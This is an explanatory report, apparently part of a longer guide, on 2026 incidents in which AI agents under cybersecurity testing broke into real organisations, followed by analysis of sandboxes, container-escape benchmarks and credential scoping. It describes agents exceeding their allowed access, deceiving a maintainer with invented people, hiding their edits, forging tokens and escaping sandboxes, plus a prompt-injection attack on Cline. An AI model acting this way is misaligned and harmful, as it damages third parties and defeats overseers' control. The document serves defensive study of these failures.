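Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its task. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

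One agent left public offers of collaboration on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, together with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. In an August statement, OpenAI (2026) says that its model GPT-5.6 Sol similarly reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The model also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, but the set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. Because some runs built on others, the formula for independent failures does not fit these results.

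AISI noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. The unsanctioned behaviour had by then gone on for up to three days, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

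According to AISI, the agents were persistently pursuing the task they had been given. Some of the prompts contained an error that led agents to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. These prompts explain only part of the behaviour, since agents in other runs did the same despite having the instructions they needed. The agents also had no rule about how to use the internet. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the target networks and several off-limits systems but did not cover the outside world. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training did not need such a rule. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models became more capable.

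Human caution did much to limit the damage. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. According to the technical report, the agent still briefly had access to that environment. No agent tried to break out of AISI's own sandbox or attack the institute's systems. AISI warns that several attempts came close to succeeding and that their failure depended on people being alert, which is less reliable than a technical barrier.

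AISI cautions that it observed a small number of events under unusual conditions, and that its own choices partly enabled them. It cannot yet tell when the agent reasoned about its targets as real people and when as part of a fictional test. The evidence so far is mixed, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is due to review the case.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for an evaluation. Such access used to be the default in cyber ranges. AISI is giving those ranges the detailed network controls its other evaluations already had, and adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It will also check that each task has a legitimate solution.

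### Why 10 in 122 is not a general failure rate

The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8 percent, cannot be used as $m$, the chance of a harmful act, for agents in ordinary use. AISI told these agents to attack something, removed the filters that paying customers get, and in some runs gave them a task that seemed to have no permitted solution. The rate also depends on which models AISI tested. It was 21 percent for Mythos 5 and zero for the other five models. Agents also reused what earlier ones had left behind, so a different order of runs might have produced a different count.

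Because of these conditions, the 8 percent figure is probably far too high for ordinary work, but a large enough fleet would cause incidents even at a much lower rate.

Researchers disagree about what the episode implies. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mitchell worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is more concerned that agents from several developers keep taking useful but unauthorised routes, and reads this as a sign that the problem does not come from one company's training. The AISI test alone cannot settle the disagreement, because its agents were told to hack.

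### Test environments connected by mistake

AISI's agents had the access AISI intended. But in tests run by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to measure their models' hacking abilities, a configuration error gave agents an internet connection they were not supposed to have. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then broke into real systems. Irregular has confirmed that the breaches were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

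This was a correlated failure with a cause outside the models. One supplier's mistake changed the effective access of every model in the test, so an operator would have gained no protection by spreading its fleet across all four developers.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for such cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, the prompt told Claude to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network and stated that there was no internet access.

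- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised the system as real, but the model never stopped on that account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
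- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The Mythos 5 case shows how one kind of access can lead to another. Anthropic had given the agent no money and no credentials for the security company. The agent needed a phone number to open an account and tried but failed to get the money for one, then found a free email service that did not require a phone number. Its network connection was enough for it to obtain working credentials. An operator using the damage formula would have put this agent in a class with no outside access.

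Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate. The two rates are not comparable, because most of Anthropic's test environments have no internet connection and many of the runs probably gave the agent no way to get out of its environment. Interpreting either rate requires knowing how many agents had the opportunity to misbehave.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because its own prompt had led Claude to treat real systems as simulated. By the end of August, it had also identified two alignment problems. The models used motivated reasoning to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase network limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet",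 rather than as claims about the environment. If someone misconfigures the sandbox, the instruction still applies, but a claim that the model has no internet access becomes false and gives the model a reason to dismiss evidence to the contrary.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026. It guessed a password at a company that shared its name with the fictional target of its test. In the other two cases, it found login details in public repositories and used them. "In all three of these instances, the model stopped," Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, told Bloomberg in a report carried by *The Business Times*. Stopping limited what happened next, but Gemini had already entered each company's systems. Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment or think they called for public disclosure, because Gemini had stopped and done no harm, according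 to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

In an August statement quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Meta said that a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's testing had let one of Meta's models reach the internet, and that the model had then exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed person who said that it changed the other company's internal systems. Irregular says that the model did not escape a sandbox or do anything sophisticated. Meta has not said whether the model exposed any data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity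 Test*.

OpenAI's case at Irregular resembled the first of Anthropic's. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into that site and used credentials it found for running the site. Irregular has found no effect beyond the site's data.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told *Scientific American* that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's had a connection by accident, and AISI's had one on purpose. Martin thinks the failure they had in common was a lack of monitoring. The dates support this, since Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April and the company didn't find it until late July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

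### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases where its agents had misused the internet during training and testing. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September 2026. The agents came from OpenAI's own training and evaluation sessions, not from ChatGPT users' conversations.

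OpenAI sends a notice when a model bypasses an organisation's security controls without permission or makes a service less available. If it is unsure whether data was meant to be public, it sends the notice anyway. A notice therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system, and the total is not a count of break-ins. The total could still rise because the review is continuing.

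OpenAI sorts the activity into five categories: bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials, injecting queries or commands, reaching the internal workings of running software, and "agent spam". Agent spam means posting material on other people's sites, which may alter information there and leave the owners to clean it up. Agents also sent training and evaluation data to outside services they were using, and OpenAI has been removing user images that the agents posted to hosting sites, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

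The most detailed report OpenAI had published by early October concerns four Australian public bodies, including Services Australia and the Victorian health department. In June, OpenAI's models accessed these bodies' websites in unauthorised ways. One of the models' tasks was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says the models did not reach any individual's patient records, medical history or criminal record. It detected the activity in mid-August and told the agencies between 10 and 24 September.

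Mitchell's explanation does not cover this case, since the task was to look up spending on skin medicine, not to hack. Companies give deployed agents ordinary research tasks like this one, although these agents were still in training or under evaluation. OpenAI has not said how many similar tasks ended without trouble. In the update quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026), OpenAI conceded that in some cases the models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". It has since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run when a model misuses the internet.

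Finding out afterwards what the agents did is expensive. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records, which it estimates would take one person 66 million years to read. According to Infobae, the search uses almost 7,000 data-centre chips, which could otherwise run agents, and costs more than half a million dollars a day. AI systems filter the results three times before human investigators examine each remaining case. OpenAI expects to find more cases, some of them months old.

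## Code execution and sandboxes

Code execution is the most general form of access an agent can be given, because one permission covers every action that the surrounding machine allows. Unlike an agent that only has a tool for checking train times, an agent that can run code can write a program that deletes a folder, copies a password file, opens a network connection or starts a hundred more programs. Removing its separate tool for deleting files would not stop it from deleting them, because a one-line program can do the same.

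Operators sometimes try to limit what an agent can do by approving only certain commands, but many harmless-looking commands can run others. Anthropic faced this problem with auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that has a second model review risky actions before they run. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, turning on auto mode cancels any standing approval for the whole command line, for general-purpose languages such as Python, or for commands that launch a project's own scripts, because any of these approvals would let the agent run arbitrary code without review. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such approvals is bound to be incomplete.

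The environment in which the code runs sets a firmer limit. In the damage formula, the sandbox largely determines $d$ for an agent that runs code. In the example fleet, $d$ was 10 units for a sandboxed instance and 100,000 for a production administrator, but the figure of 10 is right only while the sandbox contains the agent.

### Four ways to isolate running code

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The common isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the kernel on the host (the underlying computer) the agent's code can reach. The ratings for slowdown and effort below come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

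| Method | Shared with the host | What a flaw could expose | Slowdown | Setup and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules on a process | The kernel and, unless the rules forbid it, the files | Whatever the rules missed or, with a kernel flaw, the whole host | Very low | Low |
| Container | The kernel, plus any folders the operator connects | The host and the other containers on it | Low | Medium |
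| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A small part of the kernel's functions | gVisor itself, then limited access to the host's kernel | Medium to high | Medium |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up | The host, if the flaw is in that software | High | Medium to high |

Under operating-system rules, the agent's program runs directly on the host, but the kernel blocks certain requests, such as writing outside one folder. macOS includes a system for this called Seatbelt, and several coding agents use a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. The rules also apply to every program that the agent's program starts, so a script cannot evade them by launching another script. The company that writes the rules does most of the work. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor built one version of its sandbox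 on Seatbelt, which Apple deprecated in 2016, and a separate version for Linux. Windows users run the Linux version because most of Windows's own isolation features suit browsers better than developer tools.

A container gives a program its own view of the files, the running programs and the network, but the program's system calls still go straight to the host's kernel. The isolation depends heavily on configuration, and one careless setting can undo it, such as giving the program access to the service that controls every container on the machine. Anthropic's example of a hardened container removes administrator powers, makes the system files read-only, cuts off the network, and limits memory and the number of processes.

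gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The substitute runs in user space, where ordinary programs run, and answers most system calls without involving the host's kernel. Pure calculation runs at almost full speed and simple system calls take about twice as long, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Software projects often contain thousands of small files, so coding agents may suffer from this more than most programs.

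A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. To reach the host, an attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, which shares the hardware among virtual machines, or in the code that imitates devices such as disks. That code can have flaws too, so Anthropic does not consider virtual machines automatically safer than gVisor. It gives both its top rating if the operator sets them up correctly.

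Firecracker, which leaves out most emulated devices, can start a small virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Ordinary virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory, and Haugland says that Cursor rejected virtual machines on Macs for both reasons.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest companies serving AI models typically use gVisor or small virtual machines, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, code that Claude executes in the chat product runs in gVisor, Claude Code uses operating-system rules, and Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a full virtual machine.

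In Anthropic's experience, established isolation software has been dependable, and the failures have come from newer software that Anthropic wrote around it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, for instance, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. The flaws came from the order in which Claude Code did things at start-up, which a stronger sandbox would not have fixed.

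### Why file limits need network limits

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer by default, including the files where developers keep cloud passwords and login keys. If an agent with this access can also contact any website, a misled agent could send a key to an attacker even if it can write only to its project folder.

Now suppose the network is off but the agent can write anywhere. It could add a line to a start-up file that the computer runs whenever the user opens a new terminal window. That line would run outside the sandbox, with the user's full network access. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns about both routes and tells users to limit network and file access together. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* adds that a sandboxed session that can write to the agent's own settings files can plant commands that run outside the sandbox the next time Claude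 Code starts.

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 tested the first route. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like ordinary set-up instructions. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Filters that look for suspicious instructions had little to detect, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits in Claude's environment could have stopped the theft. Either blocking the connection or making the file unreadable would have been enough in this case, but an operator who uses only one of these limits depends on it having no gaps.

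An agent can still leak data when both its file access and its network access are limited. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder caused Claude to upload other files from that folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude was allowed to read the files, and Anthropic's service was an approved destination. Anthropic now checks whose account each upload goes to.

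### Sandbox defaults in three coding agents

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor can all run commands on a developer's own computer. The table compares their defaults, as described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| | Claude Code (June 2026) | Codex (June 2026) | Cursor (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No, the user switches it on | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode, for commands that can run inside it |
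| Network inside the sandbox | Closed until the user approves a site | Off | Open to a built-in list of sites |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project folder | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder and temporary folders |
| How a user can remove the limits | Leave the sandbox off and skip permission prompts | Choose full access | Choose "Run Everything" |

Without its sandbox, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Codex has tighter defaults than Claude Code or Cursor, and even its web search returns stored results instead of live pages. Cursor's list of allowed sites covers dozens that developers need for installing software, including GitHub. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* names GitHub as an example of a destination so broad that an agent could use it to send data out.

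Cursor's sandbox, like Claude Code's, lets commands read files outside the project by default. In October 2026 Cursor added an option that makes the agent ask first. Codex users can stop the agent from reading chosen files, such as those that hold passwords, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

A sandbox can also restrict less than an operator expects. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start. Connectors, separate programs that link the agent to other services, run on the host without those limits. If the sandbox can't start because required software is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. A company that counted its sandboxed instances from their settings alone could therefore get the access share wrong.

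Administrators can close some of these gaps by requiring the sandbox for every developer and preventing Claude Code from starting without it, but a developer can still add commands to the list of those that run outside it. OpenAI allows its own staff to use only the two sandboxed modes of Codex and does not give the agent open-ended outbound network access.

All three products also have a cloud version that keeps the agent off the developer's computer. In the cloud, Codex runs in a container, Claude Code in a virtual machine and Cursor on its own machine.

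Published figures on sandbox use come from the companies that sell the agents. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. In February 2026, Haugland reported that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. The figures are not directly comparable because one counts prompts and the other counts stops. Neither measures how much damage the sandbox prevented.

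Haugland also reports that a third of requests on supported platforms were running inside Cursor's sandbox, although some of the rest may never have run a command. The sandboxed share has probably risen since May 2026, when Cursor made a mode that uses the sandbox its recommended default.

### How often agents escape from containers

Marchand and colleagues measured how well agents could escape from flawed containers. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each with one known kind of weakness, ranging from simple configuration mistakes to kernel bugs. The agent could run commands in the container and was told to escape, but it was not told which weakness was present. It succeeded if it read a particular file on the host. UK AISI, which developed the benchmark with a researcher at the University of Oxford, put each container inside a hardened virtual machine so that an escaped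 agent could not reach any real system.

The first round of tests gave each model five attempts per task.

| Weakness in the container | Result for the largest models |
|---|---|
| Easy to exploit (under 30 minutes for a security professional) | High success rates |
| Intermediate | 40% for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Hard (the top two levels) | 0% |

The easy tasks resemble mistakes developers make when they set up tools quickly. Across all tasks, Opus 4.5 escaped in 49 percent of attempts, compared with 18 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku and 16 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

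These rates were soon out of date. Within two months of the paper's first publication, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was scoring too high on the benchmark for it to measure further progress. The newer models could also use up to 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million. Marchand and colleagues had already found that success rose steadily as the token budget multiplied, so some of the improvement may have come from longer attempts.

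Every container in the benchmark had a deliberate weakness, so even a perfect score does not mean that an agent could escape from a well-configured one. Marchand and colleagues also did not test escapes from gVisor or virtual machines, so the case for those stronger methods rests on how they work and on their record against human attackers. But configuring a sandbox correctly is hard even for specialists. While building the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended ways for models to reach the protected file, some of them through default passwords left in the surrounding virtual machine.

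The agents were also told to escape, unlike agents in ordinary use. There are a few cases without such orders. In 2024, OpenAI reported that during a hacking test its o1 model had found a misconfigured container service on the test system and used it to read protected files. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task. The benchmark can help estimate how likely an agent is to succeed if it tries to escape, but not how likely it is to try, and neither company has published a rate for such behaviour.

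Both chances matter for a fleet. Suppose 10,000 instances run in copies of one container that contains an intermediate mistake. If each instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to escape and a 40 percent chance of succeeding when it tries, the chance that at least one gets out is

$$1-(1-0.0001\times 0.4)^{10{,}000}\approx 33\%$$

Operators usually copy the same container for every instance, so one mistake in it gives the whole fleet the same weakness. The operator can also remove the weakness everywhere by correcting the original and restarting the fleet.

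### One coding task in three environments

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop and run the tests. An attacker has altered one of the project's test scripts, and the agent runs it without noticing the change. The script deletes whatever it can, looks for passwords and tries to send them out.

In the first case, the agent works on the developer's laptop with no sandbox. In the second, it works in a container that has write access to the project folder and an ordinary internet connection. In the third, the code runs in a virtual machine that holds a copy of the project and has no network connection. The harness runs outside the virtual machine and passes commands in, so the agent can still use its model.

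| | Laptop | Container | Virtual machine without network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the script could delete | Every file the developer can change | The project folder | The copy of the project |
| Passwords it could read | Cloud keys, code-hosting tokens, private login keys and any passwords in the project | Any in the project folder | Any in the copy |
| Systems it could contact | The internet and the company's internal network | The internet and any internal systems the container can reach | None |
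| What it would need to reach the host | Nothing, since it runs there | A configuration mistake or a kernel flaw | A flaw in the hypervisor or imitated devices |
| Recovery | Restore the laptop and replace every exposed key | Restore the project and replace the keys in it | Delete the virtual machine |

The container protects the developer's other files, but it may not protect the shop's database. Many projects keep a settings file with a database password in the same folder as the code. If that password opens the live database, the script can log in over the container's network connection and delete customer orders. Making the folder read-only would protect the code, but the script could still read the password, so Anthropic recommends removing such files before giving the agent access to a folder.

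In the virtual machine, the script can read the same password but has no direct way to use it or send it. The agent could still do harm outside the sandbox if it returns a bug fix with a security hole and the developer installs it on the live site. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, RedCode, which tested 19 language models on more than 4,000 risky pieces of code. Agents were more likely to reject dangerous operating-system actions than code with subtle bugs, which a sandbox cannot catch.

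In the damage formula, these three agents would belong to three different access classes, even if the operator called them all "coding agents".

### When a sandbox gets in the way

The virtual machine is the safest choice in the example, but the agent might not finish the task there. If the tests need a software library that nobody installed in advance, the agent can't download it. Haugland notes that even basic build and test commands often need unexpected permissions, and that a simple sandbox would block those commands. Some common tools don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, including Docker, which many developers use to run containers.

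A blocked agent may also waste time. Cursor's engineers found that agents kept retrying the same command without asking for the permission it needed. They changed the error messages to include the limit that caused the failure and, in some cases, a suggestion to ask for more access. Agents then recovered much more often, but each request for access gives the user another chance to approve something outside the sandbox.

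Anthropic describes sandboxing in Claude Code as safe but "high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. A setting that skips permission prompts needs no maintenance but offers no protection. Users who tire of maintaining a sandbox can also turn it off, though the developers of Zed, a code editor, warn in their documentation that a disabled sandbox is not very effective.

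A slightly looser sandbox that developers leave on can therefore be safer for an operator than a strict one that some turn off. Suppose a strict sandbox limits damage to 1 unit per instance, a looser one limits it to 10, and an unsandboxed instance can do 10,000. If just 1 percent of developers turn off the strict sandbox, the average potential damage per instance rises to about 101 units, compared with 10 if everyone keeps the looser one on. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever unsandboxed agents can do far more damage than sandboxed ones.

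Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, is for people who would otherwise skip the permission prompts. In tests, the reviewing model missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That is much better than no check, but a sandbox blocks a forbidden action whether or not a model recognises the danger.

Designers can also avoid some of the conflict by setting different limits for different stages of a task. Codex's cloud version allows network access while it installs the software a project needs, then removes any passwords and disconnects the network by default before the agent starts work. With the network off, the agent can't download a library that it discovers it needs halfway through. Cowork makes a similar compromise with files by offering a mode in which the agent can read and change them but not delete them.

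A sandbox that works well also lets people supervise the agent less. Docker's sandbox product runs Cursor without approval prompts by default, and Anthropic publishes a ready-made container so that Claude Code can run unattended. This is reasonable if the sandbox contains the agent, but a configuration mistake is more dangerous when nobody is watching. Isolation can also hide the agent from security software. Companies testing Cowork found that their monitoring programs could not detect activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

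## Credentials and inherited permissions

In the online-shop example, a leftover password could let the malicious script reach the live database from inside a container, because most services accept a valid credential from anyone who presents it.

### What a token carries

The simplest credentials are passwords and API keys, strings of characters that a service compares with its records. Many tokens are short signed statements that name their issuer, the person or program they identify, the service they are meant for (the audience) and their expiry time. Some also list scopes, the actions they allow. An email assistant's token might identify Maria's account, work only at the mail server, allow reading but not sending, and expire in an hour.

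Other systems store permissions separately from the token. Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across groups of machines, uses the token to identify an account and then looks up what that account may do. An administrator can therefore give every agent using that account more permissions without issuing a new token.

A service checks a token's signature with a public key. The issuer signs new tokens with the matching private key, called the signing key, so losing that key is much more dangerous than losing a token. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains that a stolen token expires, while someone with the signing key can keep making tokens with any identity and audience they choose. The issuer has no record of these tokens because it never issued them.

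OpenAI's agents took a signing key from Hugging Face during the July 2026 intrusion and used it to forge tokens. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells credential-management software, reports that investigators saw the agents use the forged tokens only to read their own private datasets.

### How an agent comes to hold a credential

An agent often uses its owner's login. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, company agents usually run as the person who created them, with that person's highest level of access.

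Other agents use a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. By default, Kubernetes gives every program it runs a file containing a service-account token, so any flaw that exposes the program's files also exposes the token.

A connector holds a credential for another service and uses it to make requests for the agent. The agent may never see the credential, but it can still do whatever the connector allows.

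Agents also find secrets in files and in environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Delinea points out that environment variables have no expiry date and no log of who read them. At Hugging Face, the agents entered only one database, using a password from an environment variable. Few operators think of such a password as something they have granted the agent, so they can easily leave it off a list of its permissions.

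### From a person to an agent, and on to other agents

Suppose Ana, a hospital employee with clearance for patient records, builds an agent that uses her login to summarise them. She shares it with Ben, who has no clearance, and he asks it about a patient. The access checks work as designed, but they check Ana's permissions rather than Ben's, so the records system returns the file and the agent summarises it for him.

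The health-care specialist in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* described this situation, which the paper calls permission inheritance. It can extend through other agents. If Ben's scheduling agent can send questions to Ana's agent, patient data can reach the scheduling agent and anyone who uses it. The paper draws on ten interviews with governance practitioners, so it is evidence of what they fear, not of how often permission inheritance happens.

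One solution is to send Ben's identity along with the request and allow access only to what both Ben and the agent may see. *Bounded Agents* applies a similar rule when one agent delegates to another. Every system in the chain then has to check more than one identity. The rule also needs an exception for agents that run on a schedule, since no user is making a request.

The permissions a user gives one agent can even pass to another that the user never chose. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes an attack on people who had authorised Cline, an AI coding assistant, to act for them. Cline's developers had set up an agent to sort bug reports, and anyone on GitHub could start it by filing one. In January 2026, an attacker filed a report with an instruction hidden in its title. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got malicious code into an official Cline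 update, which installed a different agent, OpenClaw, with full system access on thousands of computers.

### One shared key and a thousand separate ones

Suppose a bookkeeping company runs 1,000 instances, one for each of its 1,000 clients. It can give them all one key that opens every client's account, or give each instance a key to its own client's account. Each instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing its key in a given month, and any misuse ruins every account the key opens. If the instances fail independently, the chance of at least one misuse in a month is

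$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

| | One broad key, shared | 1,000 separate narrow keys |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts lost in a single misuse | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one misuse in a month | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Expected monthly loss if instances fail independently | 95 accounts | 0.1 accounts |
| Expected monthly loss if all instances fail together | 0.1 accounts | 0.1 accounts |

If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing its key, replacing a shared broad key with separate narrow ones cuts the expected loss by a factor of about 950, even though the agents are no more reliable. If a shared flaw instead creates a 1 in 10,000 chance that every agent misuses its key at once, separate keys don't reduce the expected loss, because together they open everything the broad key does.

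Credentials also weaken the link between the number of agents and the damage. A single instance with the broad key has an expected loss of 0.1 accounts a month, the same as all 1,000 instances with narrow keys. But the number of instances still matters when many share the broad key, since doubling such a fleet from 1,000 to 2,000 would raise the monthly chance of losing every account from 9.5 to about 18 percent.

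A shared key also makes an incident harder to investigate. If the service's log records only the key, staff cannot tell which of the 1,000 instances used it. Replacing the key to cut off one instance would interrupt all the others.

The company would lose most of the benefit of separate keys if it stored them all in one place that any instance could read. Hugging Face had a similar problem when the agents obtained 136 keys in a single read of one stored object.

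One of those keys belonged to an internal connector that Hugging Face used to manage several clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a set-up error had given the connector's account full administrator rights. The same credential worked across clusters, so the agents gained administrator access to two of them within one second and later reached most of the others.

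If Hugging Face had used a separate credential for each cluster and stored the credentials apart, each theft would have given access to only one cluster. After the intrusion, IMDA, a Singapore government agency, advised companies to divide their clusters so that credentials stolen from one machine open only a limited part of the system.

Another of the 136 keys let new machines join Hugging Face's private network, which ran on software from the company Tailscale. The agents used this reusable key to enroll 181 machines. Each received the same access as a machine that runs automated software tests, according to a Tailscale post quoted by the link blog skybrian-links.

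### Exposed OpenClaw installations

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on a user's computer. It is most useful with access to the user's email, calendar, files and chat accounts, so a single installation can hold credentials for many of that person's accounts.

Some users have left the agent's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, found that outsiders could use a misconfigured page to read the agent's whole configuration file, including every credential it used. They could also read months of private messages, send messages as the owner and change what the owner saw. Krebs on Security reported in March 2026 that a quick search turned up hundreds of exposed installations. That figure is not a full count and does not show how many owners lost anything.

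The damage formula excludes credential theft by outsiders because it covers only harmful acts by agents. An outsider can steal the passwords stored in an exposed installation even if the agent does nothing wrong. Operators therefore need to consider that credentials can leak from an agent, as well as that the agent might misuse them.

### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the first changes on 16 July. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The table combines the disclosure with Delinea's and noze's descriptions of the fuller account.

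| Weakness | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|
| Programs could obtain the cloud credentials of the machine they ran on | Blocked their access to the service that supplies those credentials |
| One administrator credential worked on several clusters | Shut down the connector that used it and started rebuilding it |
| Some programs did not yet use workload identity | Moved them to it |
| Clusters would start programs with control over the whole machine | Introduced stricter rules on what a cluster may start |
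| Services accepted valid credentials from unfamiliar networks | Committed to tighter limits on origin and to tools that flag unexpected use |
| Credentials could have leaked without leaving clear evidence | Replaced all credentials used by its infrastructure, including those on clusters the agents never entered |

Hugging Face also fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, and wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. Delinea considers replacing credentials the largest cost of the incident. When keys are long-lived, shared and stored together, a company cannot prove which ones an intruder missed, so it has to replace them all. Delinea has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative to long-lived keys, but the extent of Hugging Face's clean-up supports it.

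### What the remedies cost

Narrow scopes limited the damage at Hugging Face. Existing permissions blocked 84 operations against the credential store and cluster keys, as well as every attempt to change cloud resources. The cloud result is weaker evidence, because the agents sent their destructive requests in a test mode that would not have carried them out. To set narrow scopes, someone has to work out what each agent needs and update its permissions when its work changes. If the scope is too narrow, the agent can't finish its task.

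Limiting a token to one audience takes almost no effort, according to trackr.live. A token meant for a storage service will then not work on the service that controls the cluster. However, an agent with permission to request new tokens can ask for one with a different audience.

Short-lived credentials have a similar weakness. Delinea's product issues Amazon cloud credentials that expire after 15 minutes by default. An agent that acts every five seconds can still take 180 actions in that time. If it can renew the credential, its access lasts as long as its session. At Hugging Face, the agents used a standard Kubernetes function to get new tokens that lasted 24 hours.

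IMDA advises companies to replace service credentials after every use. If each call to a service counts as a use, a fleet of 1,000 instances that each make 200 calls would need 200,000 credentials. The system that issues them would have to keep up with the calls, and agents would stop working whenever it failed.

Workload identity removes the need to store a long-lived secret. The platform confirms which program is requesting access, often by checking where it is running, and gives it a short-lived token. Tailscale says this approach could have reduced the risk from its stolen key. It does not protect against an agent that takes over the program, because the platform would give the agent the program's token. The agents at Hugging Face did something similar when they obtained a machine's credentials from the cloud provider, so blocking that route mattered.

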